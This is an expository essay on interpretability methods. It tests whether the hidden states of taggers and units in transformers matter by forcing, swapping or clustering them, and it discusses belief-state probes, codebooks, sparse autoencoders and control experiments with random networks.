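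The algorithm for forcing a state is more than twenty years old. In *Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields*, Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues built a program that fills in address books from web pages and emails. When a user corrects one field, the program holds the states for those words fixed and decodes the rest again. For example, if it has labelled "Charles" as the first name and "Stanley" as the last, and the user corrects the first name to "Stanley", the program changes the last name to "Charles". Correcting one random error per faulty record in this way reduced the expected number of user actions from 0.73 to 0.63 per record. The states in that program correspond to labels, but the same method works for hidden states.

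Kristjansson and colleagues also ran the forward algorithm under constraints, including some that forbid a state, and divided the result by the unconstrained total to estimate the model's confidence in a field. For hidden states, this calculation can reveal an effect too small to change any label.

### Undoing splits in a grammar

During training, Petrov and colleagues decided which splits to merge back by estimating how much less probable the training trees would be without each one.

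The test uses two scores for each subcategory $A_x$ of a symbol $A$ at a given place in a tree. The inside score is the probability that the subcategory produces the words beneath it. The outside score is the probability of the rest of the sentence together with that subcategory at that place. Multiplying the two and adding up over all subcategories gives the probability of the sentence $w$ and its tree $T$:

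$$P(w,T)=\sum_x P_{\text{in}}(A_x)\,P_{\text{out}}(A_x)$$

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the relative frequencies of two subcategories in the training data. A merged subcategory would produce words in proportion to those frequencies, and the surrounding tree could call for it wherever it called for either of the two:

$$P_{\text{in}}(A)=p_1P_{\text{in}}(A_1)+p_2P_{\text{in}}(A_2)$$

$$P_{\text{out}}(A)=P_{\text{out}}(A_1)+P_{\text{out}}(A_2)$$

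Putting these into the first equation gives $P_n(w,T)$, the probability after a merge at place $n$ only. The estimated effect of merging everywhere is the product of the ratios over all sentences $i$ and all places $n$ where the symbol occurs:

$$\Delta(A_1,A_2)=\prod_i\prod_{n}\frac{P_n(w_i,T_i)}{P(w_i,T_i)}$$

Suppose proper nouns have two equally common subcategories, first names and surnames, which produce "John" with probabilities 0.02 and 0.001. Just before a surname, let their outside scores be 4 and 1, omitting a tiny common factor that cancels in the ratio. Before the merge, the probability is 0.02 × 4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.081. Merging averages the two production probabilities and adds the outside scores, which gives 0.0105 × 5 = 0.0525, or 0.65 times the original. Over a hundred such places, the product of these ratios would be about $10^{-19}$, so the split would be kept.

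If the context favoured neither subcategory, with outside scores of 2.5 each, the probability would be 0.0525 both before and after the merge. In general, undoing a split does not change the probability at a given position if both subcategories fit the word equally well, or if the context makes them likely in their usual proportions. A split therefore helps only by linking the words beneath a symbol to the context around it.

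The product is approximate because it treats each place separately, although a merge would affect several places in the same tree. Petrov, Pauls and Klein (2007), in *Learning Structured Models for Phone Recognition*, applied the test to HMMs for speech, replacing inside and outside scores with backward and forward ones. They warned that the approximation might greatly overestimate the loss, because a speech sound lasts for several consecutive slices of a recording and its states therefore often follow one another. So they also merged each pair in a copy of the model and recomputed the likelihood of all the data, which took much longer and gave no noticeable improvement. Undoing a quarter of the splits in each round reduced both the number of states and the error rate.

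When training grammars, Petrov and colleagues undid half the splits in every round by merging subcategories back together. After five rounds, accuracy was 1.1% higher with merging than without it. After six rounds, the grammar had 1,043 subcategories instead of 6,273 and was just as accurate, so five out of six subcategories were not needed for accuracy.

Nobody published word lists for the merged subcategories, so we don't know how many of them people could have named. But the procedure doesn't take into account whether a subcategory has a clear meaning, so many of the discarded ones probably looked as sensible as those that survived. The result also doesn't show that the larger grammar made no use of its extra subcategories, because a grammar may rely on a distinction even if another grammar, trained without it, can make up for its absence. Retraining without a state tests whether a tagger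 needs it, but testing whether a trained tagger relies on that state requires intervening on the tagger itself.

Whether a distinction is useful also depends on the task. In *Dependency parsing with latent refinements of part-of-speech tags*, Müller, Farkas and colleagues (2014) trained an HMM by splitting and merging, this time undoing 75% of the splits in each round, and gave its hidden states to a parser as extra information. One state for proper nouns had surnames such as "Keating" and "Papandreou" as its most frequent words, and another had companies such as "Sony" and "NBC". The table counts how often such words were part of a longer name, modified another noun or were the subject of a verb:

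| | Part of a name | Modifier of a noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proper nouns | 962 | 662 | 468 |
| Surname state | 10 | 27 | 206 |
| Company state | 24 | 50 | 137 |

Subjects make up 22% of these cases for proper nouns in general, but 85% for the surname state and 65% for the company state. The difference between the two states therefore carries some grammatical information. Overall, the states raised the parser's accuracy slightly, from 90.34% to 90.57%. Most of the English models also gave the word "of" its own state. This state is easy to name, and it helps the HMM because "of" is frequent and has a very specific context. But Müller and colleagues point out that it can't help a parser that already receives the word itself.

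A researcher could run the exact version of the merge test on the 2017 tagger. For each of the 2,016 pairs in a block of 64 states, the researcher would merge the two states and measure how much less probable the correct labels became on held-out text. The faster approximation can't be applied directly because a CRF's forward and backward totals are not probabilities. These totals differ between equivalent transition tables, so their sums and averages would differ too.

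### What the examples from the two taggers support

As evidence that their 2017 tagger has memory, Thai and colleagues compared its labels for "Boston" in a baseball report and for "Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits" with those of a model without hidden states. The two models were trained separately, so their encoders and all their other learned scores differ too. The difference in F1 and the two hand-picked sentences make it plausible that hidden states help with such cases, but they can't show which state was responsible.

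An intervention could settle this for the "Association" example. Thai and colleagues credit a special state for "the" with holding the organisation's name together. The intervention would force "the" into each of the other organisation states in turn, leaving the words, the encoder and the label of "the" unchanged. If "Taiwan Straits" then became a location, the special state would be responsible. If it remained part of the organisation with most of the other states, the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as better token scores for "Taiwan" and "Straits".

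The "Boston" example needs more steps. The first obvious baseball term is "3-for-3", and the player's name, "Mo Vaughn", comes between it and "Boston". Since the encoder takes one word at a time, information about baseball could reach "Boston" only through the states of all the words in between, so the two person states, as well as the O states, would have to distinguish sport from other news. A simpler explanation is that a place name followed by "'s" and a person's name may be a team often enough for the model to label "Boston" an organisation without any baseball terms. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could first swap "3-for-3 with a walk" for words from another subject. If "Boston" remained an organisation, this example would be no evidence of a memory for baseball. If it became a location, averaging the transitions of one state at a time between "Boston" and "3-for-3"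 would show where the information travelled.

The 2018 examples from Thai and colleagues have the same limitation. In one citation, the ordinary CRF put the first names of two different authors next to each other, and the hidden-state model did not. Avoiding that error may not require hidden states, because an ordinary chain can penalise a pair of adjacent labels. In another citation, the hidden-state model labelled a whole phrase as the title, although part of it could have been the name of a book series. In a third, it correctly predicted that the citation contained both a book title and a series but assigned them to the wrong words, which shows that a model can follow a rule about which fields occur together and still mislabel the text.

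The nursing records are a better example. The annotators give one label to the most general description of a nurse's shift and another to the details. In one record, the hidden-state model labelled a phrase as a detail because a general description had already occurred, although the same phrase has the general label in the training data. The model therefore did more than repeat a memorised label. But the 2018 encoder reads the whole record, so it could have detected the earlier description without the chain.

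The natural test here is to forbid the general label's states on the first description and decode again. If the later phrase switches to the general label, the chain was enforcing the rule. If it keeps the label for details, the token scores probably determined its label. Repeating this over all 101 records, with each model applied to the record left out of its training, would show how often the label switches.

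### Switching codes on in a transformer

Researchers have used interventions of this kind on larger networks, but first they had to give those networks discrete states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At chosen points in the network, they replaced the vector of activations with the sum of the few most similar vectors from a learned list, called a codebook. Each vector in the codebook is called a code, and it is either on or off. Like hidden states, codes have numbers but no given meaning.

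The first test used artificial data in which the right answer was known. A machine with 100 states, each leading to ten others with equal probability, produced sequences of two-digit numbers, and a four-layer transformer learned to predict the next digit. Some codes fired on particular states of the machine, with an average precision of 97.1%. At the same recall, the best single neuron for each state had an average precision of 70.5%.

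Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the active codes with those for another state. When they did this in all the feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), the predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing a single feedforward layer, or only the attention layers, had much less effect. Because a transformer can store the same information in several places, one ineffective swap is weak evidence that a code has been misnamed. A negative result is easier to interpret in a tagger, which has only one hidden state per token.

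For language models, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, read the tokens and kept the codes that seemed to indicate a topic. Switching these codes on while a model with 410 million parameters wrote new text had the following effect. The figures are the percentages of texts that mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No codes switched on | One code per codebook replaced | All active codes replaced |
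|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The codes clearly can influence the topic. The "all codes" column is less informative about the codes' normal role, because that intervention removes everything else those codebooks would have passed on. Another useful test would be to switch the codes off in texts about football and see whether the topic fades.

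Discrete codes also reduced performance. The transformer whose codes closely matched the machine's states produced valid sequences of states 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the original network. The language model in the table predicted 46.68% of tokens correctly, down from 50.52% and about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. A code's role in the modified network may therefore differ from anything in the original one.

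Some codes would have been hard to name from a word list. One was active in passages about fighting, but could fire on "the" and not on the word "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later. The 2017 tagger's special state for "the" might be similar.

Discrete states are not necessarily interpretable. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined a network that has 512 codes and learns to predict what happens in a survival game. For each code, they located the parts of the image that mattered most and compared them across scenes. A few codes consistently matched things such as grass, water or stone, but most were hardly more consistent than randomly chosen parts of images. Eaton and colleagues suggest that nothing in training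 pushed the network to give each object its own code, because it always used many codes together to reconstruct the whole image.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebook features for relying mainly on qualitative judgements of what codes mean, and for changing the network so much that it runs more slowly. The first objection applies more to the language models than to the artificial data, where the precision figures and the swaps are quantitative. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) places a single codebook after the attention layer's output rejoins the network's main stream, to prevent information from leaking past it. This makes the codebook more like a tagger's layer of hidden states, but performance fell sharply with only one active code per token, so the final design uses several.

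Interventions on discrete codes should also replace whole codes, because smaller changes may have little effect. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small changes to the input of a codebook had almost no effect on the images a network produced, because the codebook rounded each changed value back to the nearest code. It proposes swapping one code for another as future work. Tamkin and colleagues had already done this in language models, and forcing a state does the same in a tagger.

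The most direct evidence that a token list can't replace an intervention comes from sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the feature's vector suggests it should promote. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those words, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability of producing them. In random samples of 100 features per layer from two language models, features rarely scored high on both.

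One feature fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, steering worked two to three times as well.

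State 192 of the 2017 tagger may have a similar division of roles, since its list contains particles but it reportedly helps label the next word.

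## What the states show about the neural network beneath them

Forcing or forbidding a state tests only the layer of hidden states at the top of a tagger. Below that layer, an encoder turns each word into a vector of features. How much a state's token list reveals about the encoder depends on the encoder's input.

### Separating the state layer from the encoder

The 2017 encoder processes one word at a time, so only the transitions can make different states fire on "Fischler" in "Franz Fischler" and in "Fischler proposed". However, the encoder's word vectors already reflected the contexts in which words appear in other text. Thai and colleagues started from vectors that an earlier program had learned by predicting each word's neighbours, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. "Miller" and "Jensen" may therefore have had similar vectors before the tagger was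 trained, and state 228 may partly reproduce a group that already existed. A researcher could check this by sorting the original vectors of all words in person names into 64 clusters and comparing these with the 64 states of the I-PER block. Training the tagger again from random word vectors would be a stricter test.

In the 2018 tagger, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions before the state layer receives its output, so the vector for a surname can already reflect the first name before it. If a state fires only on surnames that follow a first name, the encoder alone may have detected the pattern, and the state may merely pass on the result.

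The division between token scores and transition scores is partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to a state's score for every token and subtracting 5 from every transition into it leaves the score of each path unchanged, as long as a separate starting score compensates at the first token. This can change which state has the highest token score without changing the model's predictions, so switching off the transitions and looking for the highest token score doesn't reliably separate the effects of the two kinds of score.

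Moving a vector from one sentence to another avoids this problem. Suppose a tagger with a recurrent encoder uses one state for "Fischler" after "Franz" and another for "Fischler" alone. A researcher can replace the vector for the second occurrence with the vector for the first, then recompute the best path. If the path through the second sentence now uses the first state, the encoder determined the choice, but if it still uses the second state, the transitions did. In the 2017 tagger the two vectors are identical, so the replacement can't change the path.

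### What a state number leaves out

A choice among 512 states carries at most 9 bits of information, or at most 6 bits once the label is known, if every label has the same number of states. The encoder's vector consists of many continuous values, so the state leaves out most of what distinguishes one vector from another.

The tagger uses more than the state number. It computes a score for each of the 512 states at every token, and a state that scores slightly below the best one at a token can still affect which path scores highest overall. In the 2017 tagger, a word's vector affects the output only through these scores, so anything in the vector that raises or lowers all of them equally has no effect on the labels.

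The encoder may therefore represent distinctions that no state shows. For example, it could separate men's first names from women's even though the same states fire on both. A researcher could test for this with a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property directly from the encoder's vectors.

The information that passes between tokens is also continuous. In the forward algorithm, the tagger carries 512 running totals from each token to the next. The single state on the best path is a discrete summary of a calculation that takes every alternative into account.

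### Beliefs over hidden states

For an HMM with known tables, dividing the forward totals by their sum gives the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. This distribution is called a belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a machine that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began would have these beliefs:

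| Digits seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. A network that didn't distinguish between them would make worse predictions one step later. The belief after "10" is split evenly between two states, so no single state number can represent it.

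Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from HMMs and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. For an HMM with three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The correct beliefs for their main example form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final layer to the triangle closely reproduced this pattern.

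Several controls tested whether the fit was flexible enough to produce such a pattern from any data. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief belonged to which input made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The match also improved gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

In another process, with 36 possible beliefs, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the correct beliefs explained the distances between the network's representations much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than distances between next-token predictions did ($R^2 = 0.31$). But the beliefs were readable only from all layers combined, so a researcher who examined a single layer would have missed them.

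These HMMs had only three to five states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also note that they found the beliefs but did not test whether the network updates them by Bayes' rule.

### Imposing four states on a transformer

Even if a transformer represents continuous beliefs, a researcher can sort its activations into a few clusters and treat each cluster as a state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests when such a summary is justified. The results below come from the revised paper, which replaced the experiments in the first version from May 2026.

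X generated sequences from HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. All of the main experiments used the same transition table $T$:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| From state 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| From state 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| From state 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three versions differ only in their symbol probabilities. In the easy version, three of the four states each produce a characteristic symbol more than 70% of the time. In the medium version the states overlap more, and in the hard version no state produces any symbol more than 25% of the time.

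For each version, X trained two-layer transformers from five random seeds to predict the next symbol. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. X then collected activations on new sequences and sorted them into four clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The Hungarian algorithm matched the clusters to the true hidden states. With the clusters fixed, X counted the transitions between them on sequences kept aside for this purpose and compared the resulting table $\hat{T}$ with the true one:

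$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij} \log\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat{T}_{ij}}$$

The error is zero if the tables match. A table with 0.25 in every cell would score 0.37. No table with four identical rows, in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one, can score below 0.30. The results were:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
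| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Cluster labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

For the easy result, an untrained transformer with the same architecture but random weights gives almost the same error as the trained one. The difference of about 0.006 is well within the variation between seeds. The result looks like strong evidence that training built a four-state machine only when it is compared with the shuffled labels alone.

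A likely explanation is that the states can nearly be inferred from the text alone. Even an untrained transformer with random weights tends to compute similar activations when the latest symbol is the same. Clustering then groups positions by their latest symbol, which in the easy version usually identifies the state that produced it. The clusters therefore follow one another much as the states do.

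In the medium version, the first state produces one symbol 45% of the time and another 35%. Nothing in a random network would systematically place these two symbols close together, but training can, because similar symbols tend to follow both. Training lowered the error here by about 0.05, and did so for every seed. Even so, the untrained network already showed more than half of the improvement over shuffled labels.

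In the hard version, even the best possible predictor would identify the current hidden state only 38% of the time, while always naming the most common state would be correct about 37% of the time. A network can predict such sequences nearly as well as possible without having four distinct regions in its activations.

X also used a linear probe to read the exact beliefs. It worked well on the trained networks, with an $R^2$ of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 from the easiest version to the hardest. But untrained networks gave nearly the same accuracy, and a probe on the last four symbols alone did slightly better in the easy version and much better in the other two. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute beliefs. This is compatible with the results of Shai and colleagues, whose probes improved during training on different processes, but it shows why each probe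 result needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

### Swapping and forcing the imposed states

The clusters could reflect the text and still matter to the trained network's output, so X tested this with two interventions. One replaced an activation with an activation from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed. The other replaced it with the average activation of a chosen cluster, and measured how far the output then was from the symbol probabilities of the matching HMM state. Lower values in the last three rows mean a closer match:

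| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Output change, swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from target, no replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance from target, average of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance from target, average of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy version, swapping activations within a cluster barely changes the output, while swapping them between clusters changes it about 27 times as much. Forcing the right cluster moves the output towards its target, and forcing a wrong one moves it away. So the trained network uses the distinction between clusters, although training didn't have to create it.

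Forcing the right cluster still leaves a distance of 0.323. One reason may be that the network rarely assigns all the probability to one hidden state. A cluster's average activation then represents a mixture of probability distributions over the hidden states, whereas the target puts all the probability on one state.

In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters have practically the same effect. Both bring the output closer to the target than no replacement does, so the intervention would have looked successful without the wrong-cluster control.

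Knowing the current cluster also reduced the average uncertainty about the next one by 0.104 nats in the easy version, 0.032 in the medium version and almost nothing in the hard one. Adding the previous cluster helped much less. A simple four-state chain therefore summarised the easy sequences reasonably well and the medium sequences more roughly.

X repeated the experiment with a different transition table, and recovery again worsened as the symbols became less informative. K-means used the correct number of states and the matching used their true labels, neither of which would be available in practice. The interventions covered only one layer and one position in the sequence.

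### Readable features in random networks

Untrained networks can also yield features that people find easy to name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared them with autoencoders trained on versions of the models with random weights. A model with random weights can't predict text, so its features can't reflect anything it has learned about language.

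Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in new examples. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when a token received a new random vector each time it occurred.

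This last control suggests why random networks have readable features. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever the same token occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that token, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that feature activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens in random models but spread over more tokens in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those later layers' features were more abstract.

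The scores also separated trained from random models better at small sizes than at large ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing.

Partly random autoencoders can also score close to fully trained ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models unchanged but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's output, against 0.72.

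In tests on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. A list of readable features can therefore be accurate for each item and still omit most of what the network represents.

Similar controls would be easy to run on a tagger. A researcher could fix the encoder at random weights, train only the state scores and transitions, and list the tokens for each state. If surnames and particles separated just as cleanly, the lists would be weak evidence of what the encoder learns. Single-word lists, such as one containing only "the", would probably be the easiest to reproduce with a random encoder. Thai and colleagues report no such control for either tagger.

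### Hidden states inside pretrained language models

The transformers that X and Shai and colleagues examined were trained only on HMM sequences. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues instead gave such sequences to twelve language models trained on ordinary text. Without further training, the models had to work out the pattern from the sequence itself. For most of the 75 HMMs tested, their predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew longer.

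That result would fit a model that tracks beliefs over hidden states, and a probe found the correct beliefs in Qwen-3-1.7B, the model that Dai and colleagues studied most closely. They then replaced activations with those from another sequence to see whether the prediction would change to match. For HMMs with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, the beliefs were readable in the first three layers, but replacing the activations had no effect there and changed the prediction only in later layers. In OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were also readable, but replacing the whole activation failed to steer the prediction.

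A failed replacement in an early layer shows that a probe can succeed at a place where the model doesn't depend on the information the probe reads. The model may still use that information elsewhere, because a transformer's later layers can attend to earlier tokens and recompute it.

Dai and colleagues also compared several algorithms that could produce good predictions. A weighted combination of recent symbols was the representation with the strongest effect on the output across their two main settings. They conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent symbols and do not carry out the full belief calculation. A researcher who relied only on the successful probe would have concluded that these models track a hidden state.

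Ordinary text makes the question harder because nobody knows its true hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden variable by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

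A probe recovered the correct probabilities for the planted state from the smaller transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was right for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the first result therefore came from recognising the eight directions rather than from learning their order.

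Jerpelea also found that averaging activations can create a misleading pattern. The averages for the eight states formed a ring in the correct order. But just after a change, activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. This alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A targeted search then found it in a different plane, where the true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders.

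The same problem could affect a tagger with a recurrent encoder. Since particles usually come just before surnames, the average vectors for their two states might be similar only because each vector contains information about the neighbouring word.

For a large model trained on ordinary text, the evidence is still preliminary. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together place each token inside a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as would be expected if they represented beliefs. In five of 13 promising groups, a token's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three randomly assembled groups. Only one of the five also did well at steering the model's text. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person,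 but its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of the best random group.

### Building readable units into a model

Clustering and autoencoders impose units on a network after it has been trained. A tagger's designers instead build the states into the model, which must use one to predict each label. Codebook features apply a similar idea to transformers, and the designers of some recent language models also name the units before training.

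Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an annotation program that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. A layer between the transformer and the output then represents these concepts. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible output token $y$ is exactly the sum of the contributions $\phi_c(y)$ from the concepts and a remainder:

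$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

The remainder $\rho(y)$ contains everything the concepts don't account for. Because the model computes its output from this sum, amplifying or suppressing a concept directly changes the score. Unlike a tagger's states, many concepts can contribute to the same token to different degrees.

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable, which also help identify the strengths and weaknesses of the 2017 tagger. The units must take part in computing the output, and the tagger's states do. The explanation must predict the effect of an intervention, and the path scores give that effect exactly. The units must also account for a stated share of the output, and the tagger's states account for all of it.

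The tagger does less well on the other two conditions. Interventions should stay within situations that training prepared the model for, and forcing the particle state on "Miller" would not. The human description of each unit must also be accurate, but nobody has tested the names of the tagger's states on new text. Steerling-8B learns units to fit names chosen in advance, whereas a tagger's states have to be named after it has learned them.

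Naming a unit in advance doesn't guarantee that it represents only the named concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation could then correctly predict the effect of changing the unit but describe its meaning incompletely. They also state that their definition covers particular questions about the output and does not make the whole network transparent. The transformer below the concept layer is still an ordinary neural network, like the encoder in a tagger.

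The concept layer appears to reduce performance moderately. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, this reduction didn't grow with scale, and measures of interpretability improved. These results make built-in units a practical option for models far larger than a tagger.

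### What carries over from small taggers

Training can separate hidden states that share a label when doing so improves later predictions. In the 2017 tagger, for example, particles and surnames have the same label, but different labels tend to follow them. Larger networks make similar distinctions. The transformers of Shai and colleagues distinguished beliefs that gave the same prediction for the next token but different ones further on. A large model won't necessarily learn the exact hidden states of its data, though, since the models that Dai and colleagues tested seemed to rely on a limited window instead.

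Every state on the best path is guaranteed to affect the output, but a cluster or feature in a transformer is not, because information can bypass it. Only an intervention can show that the model uses a particular cluster or feature.

A single list of states is also less suitable for a large model. *Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 follow-up to the work on beliefs, trained transformers on data from several HMMs at once. According to Jerpelea's summary, the networks represented a separate belief for each HMM in nearly independent parts of their activations. For three hidden variables with four values each, separate lists would need 12 entries in total, while a single list would need 64 to cover every combination.

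Naming a unit by where it is active is no more reliable in large models. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) examined which individual numbers in the activations of four language models indicated a concept in the input, and which helped produce it in the output. The two sets hardly overlapped. Reversing the signs of the numbers that indicated a concept made the model less likely to produce that concept, but pushing them in the direction associated with the concept did not make the model more likely to produce it.

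Controls matter more for larger models. Researchers can retrain a tagger several times and examine every state, but this is rarely practical for a large language model. Heap and colleagues also found that the scores of random networks came closer to those of trained networks as the models grew, which suggests that a readable description is weaker evidence of learning in a large model than in a small one.
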